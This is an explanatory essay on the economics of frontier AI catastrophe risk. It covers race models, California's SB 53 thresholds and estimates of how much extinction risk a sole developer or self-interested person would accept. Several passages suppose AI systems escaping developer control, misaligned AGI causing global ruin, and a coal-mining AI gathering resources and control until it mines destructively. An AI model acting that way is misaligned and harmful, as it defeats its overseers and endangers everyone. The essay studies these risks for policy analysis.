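# Extinction-level and partial AI catastrophes, and the risk a sole developer would accept

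## Who is hurt when an AI project goes wrong

A developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, must decide how much danger to accept before it trains or releases each new model. It can test for longer, put more computing power into safety research, or hold a model back, but each of these takes time and money. A developer with no rivals would still face this choice, so rivalry cannot be the whole explanation for the danger that developers accept. Much of the literature explains it by rivalry, on the grounds that a company that waits may lose the market to one that does not.

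Suppose there is only one AI developer, and two accidents are possible. In the first, an AI system escapes control and kills everyone, including the developer's own directors and engineers. In the second, a system brings down the power grid, banks and food supply of a distant region where the developer has no staff, customers or property, and hundreds of thousands of people die. Suppose the developer could reduce the probability of either accident by the same amount for the same price. Would it guard equally against both?

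Economists compare real decisions with those of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. A planner would spend more to prevent extinction than a regional disaster, because extinction takes far more lives, but would still spend heavily to protect the distant region. The developer might spend a fair amount on preventing extinction and almost nothing on the region. The test is whether its precautions fall further short of the planner's for the regional disaster than for extinction, not whether it puts equal effort into preventing both.

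The difference between the two accidents is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Smoke from a factory is the textbook example. A developer internalizes a cost when it bears the cost itself, either because the harm also reaches it or because a court or regulator makes it pay. A developer that escapes most of the damage has too little reason to wait. External benefits have the opposite effect, because a developer that collects only a small part of the value of a new medicine has too little reason to hurry.

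A sole developer is a company, a state or a joint project that builds frontier AI with no rival close enough to affect its choices. Nobody holds that position now. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safety audits with the White House. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the accord as a test case for a model of competing labs. A sole developer can still have a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a leader who knows from reliable monitoring that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. While that lasts, the leader can choose as if the rival did not exist.

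### From fifty people to most of humanity

An extinction-level catastrophe kills everyone, including the people who decided to take the risk. A partial catastrophe is a very large harm that leaves many people alive, possibly including the developer's decision-makers. Partial catastrophes vary enormously in size, and recent American law provides a convenient lower bound.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property losses (*California SB 53 September 2025*, from AGORA's archive of AI laws, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,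 evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

Legislators chose the number 50 and could easily have chosen another. An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act began with 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced this with California's definition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In federal politics, Anthropic has since used the same pair of figures as the condition for blocking a model in a confidential draft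 proposal, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The statutory minimum for a catastrophe is fifty-one serious injuries, the toll of a bad train crash. A pandemic that killed 99 people in every 100 would still be a partial catastrophe, because about 80 million people would survive. Its death toll would be more than a hundred million times that minimum.

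The statute sets no upper limit on harm, so it puts the train crash and human extinction in the same class. That is reasonable for a disclosure law but doesn't help much in predicting what a developer will do. The statute's definition is also narrower than "partial catastrophe" in ways that matter for a sole developer. Thousands of separate events might slowly ruin a country's economy without ever amounting to a single incident. And the definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could exempt much of what a federal AI project did.

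### Everyone, outsiders, or the developer alone

The size of a catastrophe does not determine who gets hurt. A famine that killed two hundred million people on another continent could leave a developer's directors unharmed, while an explosion that killed sixty people at its headquarters could kill them all. Tan contrasts the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work, with two kinds of loss that economists already knew how to handle. The contrast is useful for sorting harms by their victims.

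Some harms, such as the ruin of a distant region, fall only on outsiders. These are ordinary externalities in public economics. Other harms fall only on the developer. When a research project fails, the firm loses its investment, which standard models of investment under uncertainty treat as the worst possible outcome. Still other harms fall on everyone. If a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, causes global ruin, the firm that deployed it suffers the same fate as the firm that held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies a term from the study of public goods, describing existential risk as non-excludable because winning a race does not protect the winner from it.

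Most actual disasters would fall partly on the developer and partly on others. Tan's examples of severe but survivable failures are large-scale economic disruption, the collapse of critical infrastructure and the destabilization of democracies. Any of these could hurt the developer to some extent, through lost customers, a lower share price or disorder near its offices. The largest partial catastrophes would threaten nearly everyone, including the people who run the developer. For a director deciding whether to run the risk, a plague that killed nine in ten people regardless of rank would not be very different from extinction, because the director would have only a one in ten chance of surviving.

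"The developer" can also mean either an organisation or the people who run it. When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders and creditors take the loss, while the people who ran it can keep their savings and their health. Extinction is unusual because the people who made the decision die too. For a state, the harm to the organisation and the harm to individuals can differ even more, since a government may survive a disaster that kills many of its citizens. Anyone who claims that a developer bears a loss therefore has to specify which people bear it and whether those people make the decisions.

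The sorting would matter much less if the same precautions worked against every kind of disaster. Tan comes close to saying that they do, arguing that survivable and existential outcomes stem from the same failure of alignment and that a developer about to deploy cannot tell which it will get, so whatever deters an unsafe deployment reduces both. This is persuasive for accidents in which a developer loses control of a system, but less so for the rest of California's list. A filter that stops a model from helping a stranger build a biological weapon does little to correct the model's own goals, and a developer worried only about its own survival could work hard on controlling its systems while neglecting what its customers do with them. Precautions against loss of control seem to overlap little with precautions against misuse, so they would give outsiders little protection from misuse as a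 by-product.

### Deterrence and full counting

Arguments about whether a developer "has an incentive" to avoid catastrophe often confuse whether the developer would lose enough to be deterred with whether it takes all of society's loss into account. A developer can be deterred from causing a harm even if it considers only its own share of the loss. Extinction is the leading example. The decision-makers would lose everything they have, which may well be enough to stop them, but their own lives are a minute part of what humanity would lose.

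Whether the prospect of a disaster deters the developer depends on the private loss, which is the developer's own loss as a fraction of what success is worth to it. Whether the developer counts the full loss depends on the share of losses borne, which runs from 0 when outsiders suffer all of the loss to 1 when the developer does. In an extinction, the private loss is very large and the share is close to 0. If a disaster ruins a distant region, both are close to 0. If a project fails and only its investors lose money, the share is 1 however small the loss, and a social planner would not object to the developer's decision even if the prospect of failure did not deter the developer at all.

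Tan shows the difference in a setting with two players. An actor that deploys only when its expected gain exceeds its own expected loss fully accounts for its own ruin. It still deploys too early from society's point of view, because it ignores the other player's ruin. Suppose a launch is free but has a one in ten chance of ending in ruin, in which case each player loses 90. The actor launches once success is worth more than 10, while a planner who counts both players' losses waits until it is worth more than 20. At a value of 15, the actor would launch even though the planner would not.

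In the same example, undercounting is sometimes harmless. The actor and the planner both hold back if success is worth 8, and both go ahead if it is worth 25. The omission changes the decision only when success is worth between 10 and 20. Much of the disagreement over extinction risk is about how wide that range is in reality. Someone who thinks the developer's fear for its own life is nearly always decisive will regard leaving out billions of other people as a technicality, while someone who thinks the prize is huge and the perceived risk small will regard it as the central problem.

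In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so a person who strongly wishes to avoid it can still take more risk than is good for society. In one of her examples, someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times more than their career. Calling off the project would severely damage that career in exchange for 1% of humanity's future. The risk of extinction therefore doesn't deter this person, because at those odds it matters less to them than the damage to their career.

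### What a race model predicts for one developer

A race model is a mathematical model in which developers weigh precaution against the chance of finishing first. The first to succeed gains a prize, such as a commercial lead or military dominance, but haste raises the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the best-known early version, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which competitors cut safety to improve their chance of winning. In Gan's model of November 2026, each lab chooses how much of its computing power goes into making AI more capable. Faster research brings success sooner and improves the lab's odds of winning the prize, but it adds to the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, but each lab considers only the risk to its own stake when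 it chooses its speed. Gan calls this the hazard externality. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69 months.

Results like that lend support to proposals to merge rival projects. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for combining frontier efforts in a single secure and transparent project, a "CERN for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) recommends at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, largely so that the developer can slow down at critical moments, and suggests that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.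 These plans respond to a fair worry, described in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that a race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

A merger gives the developer time but doesn't guarantee that it will use the time for safety. A race model with only one developer predicts whether it will. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a unified project would balance development and safety research at a more appropriate level, but a level that is appropriate for the project's members could still be dangerous for everybody else. In Tan's account, a leader with no near rival goes back to weighing its own expected gains against its own expected losses. A developer using that test launches at 15 in the example above. Gan states that the common rule is not socially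 optimal either, since the labs' joint interest leaves out both the benefits to consumers and any catastrophe losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Acting as one makes the labs count the risks they impose on each other, but it gives them no new reason to count the risks they impose on the rest of the world.

Wider membership changes this somewhat, because it leaves fewer outsiders. Forethought proposes nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would require a simple majority. The nine countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Other countries would receive some of the equity if they agreed not to train frontier models. This would give them a share of the gains from success, but it would not make the project bear any of their losses if a disaster struck them and spared its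 members.

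## The case that extinction risk restrains whoever creates it

A sole developer that kills everyone also kills its own directors, leaving nobody to enjoy the prize. Directors who want to go on living therefore have a reason to avoid extinction, even if they don't care about humanity.

According to the argument from self-interest, a developer with no rival should hold back until the danger is small, because waiting only postpones the gain, while going ahead too early risks losing everything. A developer would build something likely to kill everyone only if a rival were pushing it or it had misjudged the danger, so a developer with no rival would do so only by misjudging the danger.

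*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, is about two rival powers, but it includes a calculation of how small the danger must be for building to be worthwhile. Each power can build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, or pause. If both pause, nothing changes, and the payoff is 0. A power that builds while the other pauses gains W with probability 1 − p and suffers doom, a loss of D, with probability p. Building is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

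When the risk is below the threshold, the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by building whether or not the other builds. Above the threshold they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause as long as the other pauses too. A power whose only rival has paused is in much the same position as a sole developer, so the same threshold applies to both. The ratio D/W is the private loss, and a private loss of 9 should stop a sole developer from running any risk above 10%.

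That ratio is open to dispute. A commenter on the essay points out that building superintelligence quickly might make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. An elderly director who believed this, and otherwise expected to die soon, could value winning about as highly as survival. Fear of death would then restrain them less, and the threshold would rise towards 50%.

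The heads of the leading companies have publicly said roughly what the argument predicts. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

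This is weak evidence, because a developer can say it would stop if everybody else did without having to change anything while the others carry on. Some critics also suspect that a government-enforced slowdown would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies, which would give those companies a reason to favour it unrelated to extinction.

### Rivalry or error

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it now, so they have to explain why anyone is trying. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a reader objecting, "If everyone dies, they die too." The cynical reply is that each person's choice makes little difference. An engineer who leaves OpenAI doesn't stop OpenAI, and if OpenAI closed, Google would carry on. The engineer's chance of dying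 is about the same either way, but staying brings a large salary and perhaps a place on the winning team. Elon Musk said something similar in June 2025, that AI was coming with or without him and he would rather take part than watch.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this is part of the explanation but doubt that it is the main part. They put more weight on self-deception, optimism, and a professional culture that has grown used to enormous risks. Inventors have often harmed themselves with their own inventions. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and the chemist Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25%. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure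 over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives accept the arguments about extinction in the abstract without really expecting to die.

Making the developer a monopolist would remove the cynical explanation only for its directors, because nobody else would build the system if they refused. An engineer there could still reason that a colleague would do the work. The other explanations would still apply. A director who believes the risk is 3% will act on that figure even if the risk is really 30%. Valier's apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. These stories show that the wish to stay alive protects people only from dangers they believe in, but not how often people misjudge the danger, since careful inventors who died of natural causes are less likely to have stories told about them.

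A few people don't regard extinction as much of a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The argument from self-interest barely applies to a developer whose leader sincerely thinks that way, but few leaders of AI companies seem to.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, with one team

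*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) expresses the case for blaming rivalry as a mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

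A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race. When µ is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then alike, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε.

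- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level, so the gain from reducing safety must equal the loss. This gives s = µ/(en) when µ is less than en. If µ is en or more, the gain never exceeds the loss, and every team chooses complete safety.

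With four teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.0025 from winning more often and lose 0.0025 from the extra danger, so it has no reason to change s. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if they also halved their enmity to e = 0.5, it would fall to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would eventually leave a single team. Their formula doesn't cover that case. Putting n = 1, µ = 0.5 and e = 1 into µ/(en) gives s = 0.5, an even chance that a team with no competitors destroys everything. This result is wrong because it depends on the term ε/µ, which measures the chance of overtaking another team. A lone team finishes first however careful it is, so it gains nothing by skimping on safety. Its expected payoff is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0, or s, so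 it does best by choosing s = 1, which makes the risk zero.

If every team knows every team's capability, the same answer emerges gradually as the lead grows. Suppose the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses the highest safety that keeps its rival from trying. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 produces a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more produces none. In general, no rival is close enough to matter when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

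The lone team's perfect safety record depends on two assumptions. The first is that precaution only slows a team in the race, since the model has no term for money, computing power or delayed income. The second is that a disaster destroys the developer's whole payoff. Under the first assumption, the second hardly affects the result. A lone team that kept nine-tenths of its payoff after a disaster would still choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing by choosing less. The size of the private loss matters once precaution uses resources or delays income, and a developer with less to lose will then take less precaution.

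The disaster in the model also does not have to be extinction. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* treats it as existential, but adds that every firm could also receive a payoff of zero after a recoverable disaster, such as widespread damage to infrastructure, if a complete ban on the technology followed. Survivors might rebuild within a generation while the developer never earned money from AI again. The developer in this model is restrained by the prospect of losing everything it wanted from the project, and a sufficiently angry public could impose that loss after a disaster that fell short of extinction.

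In a newer model, rivalry also leads to recklessness. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of competitors is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Firms in such a crowded market fit the cynical explanation exactly, because they build AGI while fully aware of the danger.

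### Disaster for the reckless alone

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it hits every team at once. Two developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. A safe developer spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability p suffers a disaster and loses its payoff. Han and colleagues call this risk "personal" because a safe rival keeps whatever it has earned.

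Developers in this model tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best move. Let p be an unsafe developer's chance of ruin and v its speed relative to a safe one. When the race is short and the prize outweighs everything else, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/v. But safe conduct prevails only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half of it against another unsafe one. If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, at a 70% risk for example, copying leads developers to act unsafely, even though the ruin falls only on the developer who risks it and all of them would be better off safe.

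Han and colleagues then let a disaster spread to the safe rival, which loses some fraction of its own payoff. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a careful developer facing a reckless one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the prize, shared disasters make reckless conduct more common. Suppose each round brings in 4, precautions cost 1 and nobody detects unsafe work. If only the reckless developer suffers the disaster, developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move can compete with reckless ones when p is above 25%. If the rival loses everything too, p has to be above 50%.

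Between rivals, a disaster that strikes both developers can restrain less than one that strikes only the developer who causes it, because it takes away the advantage the careful developer would have had over the careless one. A sole developer has no careful competitor who could come out ahead, so this difference disappears. It might still hurry, because finishing sooner is valuable in itself in the short race. If it compared its own payoffs, it would skip precautions whenever p was below 33%.

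### Two firms facing a common disaster

The threat of shared ruin seems to restrain rivals more when they can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model, written in the weeks after Amodei's call, of when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and the hazard either stays constant or grows with the size of that lead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

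Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows, with α larger than β. A racing firm's capability grows faster than safety research by 1 − g. When both firms race, each firm's profit growth is higher by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both kept pace with safety research. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, because its rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh use these two quantities as cutoffs for the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety boundary worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

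| Effective hazard | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with safety research cannot keep to its pace permanently |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

When the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms would rather race than have both slow down, because the danger is small relative to the profits. Between 0.5 and 1, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. At 0.9, for example, a leader whose rival is racing earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits if it races straight away, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, though it would be better off if both slowed down. Above 1, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

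A more dangerous technology thus produces more restraint, as the argument from self-interest implies, though Tan's model of preemption suggests the opposite. However, if capabilities are already far enough ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because those capabilities stay dangerous during a pause and the leader would lose more than it gains by waiting for safety to catch up.

The same arithmetic applies to a firm with no rival. If its profits also grow at rate 2 with its own capability, it keeps pace with safety research when the effective hazard is above 1 and races when the hazard is below 1. At a hazard of 0.7, a lone firm would race, while two rivals could hold each other to a safe pace. This is because the lone firm keeps the whole gain from its progress, whereas two racing firms each lose half of theirs to the other's progress. Removing a rival can therefore remove a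 reason for restraint, at least where firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh reach a result more favourable to a monopolist. In their model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A monopolist keeps going until the percentage gain in profits from a little more progress is no greater than the chance that this progress causes a catastrophe. If one more step would raise all its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of ending them, it takes the step. Competing firms never stop earlier than the monopolist would, and they often go much further.

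In one of their illustrations, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 as the technology advances, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises. A firm whose market share doesn't depend on being ahead stops when the hazard reaches 0.3, by which time the accumulated chance of disaster is 22%. If a technical lead wins a moderate amount of market share, both firms continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 78%. Rivalry accounts for most of the danger, but even without it a firm accepts a 22% chance of losing everything it has, because in this model it can't have the profits without the risk.

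In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects a firm only by ending its profits, so the firms in their model would behave the same way whether the disaster closed the industry or killed everyone on Earth. They note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took any of society's losses into account.

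## The case that even extinction is only partly counted

Extinction would kill a real company's directors as well as end its profits, so they have more to lose from it than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But most of the lives at stake are other people's, as Katja Grace points out in her piece for AI Impacts.

In her example, a person decides whether to call off a model that has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Suppose this person values humanity's future ten times as much as their career, the most that the example allows. A 1% chance of losing that future is then as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career. They would lose more than a tenth by calling off the project, so they go ahead. Someone who stood to lose half their career would have to value humanity's future at more than 50 careers before a 1% risk stopped them. The choice may also come up again, and a developer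 that accepted a separate 1% risk with each of twenty successive models would run a total risk of 18%.

Without rivals, a developer would lose the excuse that others will build the system anyway, but the calculation about careers would not change. Caution would require less sacrifice, though, because a sole developer can postpone a project instead of abandoning it, and nobody will take its place while it waits. A tenth of a 40-year career is four years, so the person in the example should accept a delay of up to four years if that removed the 1% risk. Grace's argument works best where making the system safe would take a very long time or where the only safe choice is to give up the project.

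### What the decision-makers leave out

The economist and Australian politician Andrew Leigh calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that the Australian Treasury published. As he describes it, the problem is that a little more safety effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes the effort. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would save eight million lives on average, but a board of ten directors would account for only a hundredth of one life in that total.

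Some of Leigh's reasons for the gap would weaken if there were only one developer. Countries and companies now hope that others will pay for safety research, and a sole developer would have no other developer to rely on. But it would still earn money from making AI more capable, while most of the value of making AI safe would go to people who paid nothing.

Developers also stand to gain more than most people if AI succeeds. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that people who help launch AGI successfully might receive outsized profits and glory. An ordinary citizen might get cheaper goods and better medicine. A founder would get those too, along with a fortune and a place in history, but each would lose only one life in an extinction.

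Extinction might take a dozen years of life from a 75-year-old and more than seventy from a newborn, so an old director may personally lose less than the average victim. Family ties reduce the difference. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a later launch than their own prospects would justify.

The harm may also come long after the reward. In many of the scenarios that worry Grace, disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it. An AI system built to mine as much coal as possible might enrich a mining company for years before it gained enough resources and control to mine destructively. A director who was 65 at the start could spend the profits and die of old age before the disaster.

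Even directors who expected to be alive might care little about a distant danger. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, although estimates vary widely. At that rate, a harm ten years away counts 6% as much as an immediate one, compared with 61% at the 5% rate typical of macroeconomic models.

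Future generations cannot correct any of this because, as Leigh points out, people who don't exist yet cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. Living people can elect a government that regulates the developer, but they will protect future generations only as far as they care about them. Extinction would also leave no one to claim compensation and no courts to award it.

### What people would risk for wealth and longer lives

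The risk a self-interested person would take depends heavily on what success offers. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explores this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In the simplest version, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop using the AI at any point and keep what it has gained.

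Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 1% of six times consumption, or 6%, so it is worth continuing. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption.

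How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra wealth loses its value as a person gets richer. Economists call this γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

With γ at 1, people would use the AI for 40 years, running a 33% risk of extinction and ending up 55 times richer if they survived. With γ at 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after running a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so they would never start.

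Jones's calculations are for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. In this simple version, everyone gets the same gain and runs the same risk, so the size of the population cancels out. An average person who cared only about their own life would therefore make the same choice as the planner.

Jones then considers accepting a single, immediate risk of extinction in exchange for either 10% annual growth instead of 2%, or unlimited consumption straight away. AI might also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

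| Curvature (γ) | Fast growth | Fast growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, while doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of more than one in four. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. Under Jones's assumptions, halving the death rate raises the total value of future life by about a third, which is enough to justify a one in four chance of losing all of it.

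The same reasoning suggests that rich directors should be unusually cautious about gambling for money. If γ is 2, someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American would value a year of life at 69 times their own consumption. Growth of 10% a year would then justify a yearly extinction risk of no more than 0.14%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. So a founder's extra profits are a weaker reason for recklessness than they first appear. The hope of a much longer life, or the wish for power or fame, could be a stronger reason.

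Bostrom focuses on how much longer people could live. He says building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone then faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to roughly 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

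Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A sole developer can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model of that choice, a person should wait until another year's improvement in safety no longer outweighs the chance of dying during the year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula puts that point at a risk of about 19%. One more year would then lower the risk of extinction by about two percentage points but bring a 2% chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. If research halved the risk every year, the person should wait until the risk fell to about 3%.

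Age makes a big difference. With the slower research, someone with ten years left instead of 40 should launch at a risk of about 48%. Bostrom also considers the opposite danger, that a single dominant developer might put off the launch forever because its leaders were always healthy enough to prefer another delay.

Most people would probably gamble less than these figures suggest. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though it wouldn't change their expected years of life. Discounting future years at 3% also cuts the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch from 97% to about 44%. But these adjustments don't always make the accepted risk low. One version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes discounting and mild risk aversion, and assumes that life after AGI would be twice as good. If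 the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people in that version wait eight years and then launch at a risk of 21%.

Some people with few years left don't want to hurry AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom estimates what would serve people's narrow interests if his assumptions about longevity are right. People may reject the gamble because they doubt those assumptions or care about others.

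### Selfish reasons to pay for safety

A person who would accept some risk of extinction might still pay a great deal to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much people should spend on reducing the danger if they place no value on future generations.

Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

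The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk that AI causes extinction after ten years. Safety work can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%. The best amount is at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly because the risk is tiny or safety work achieves too little.

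The baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high for its own assumptions. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over the decade, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158%. That much spending would make sense only if the danger were greater or safety work more effective. The underlying point doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because removing even a 1% risk to one's own life is worth a lot of money.

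A real developer might not spend that money, because the protection would mostly benefit other people. In Jones's model, people are selfish towards future generations, but they cooperate perfectly with each other and all pay the same amount towards safety.

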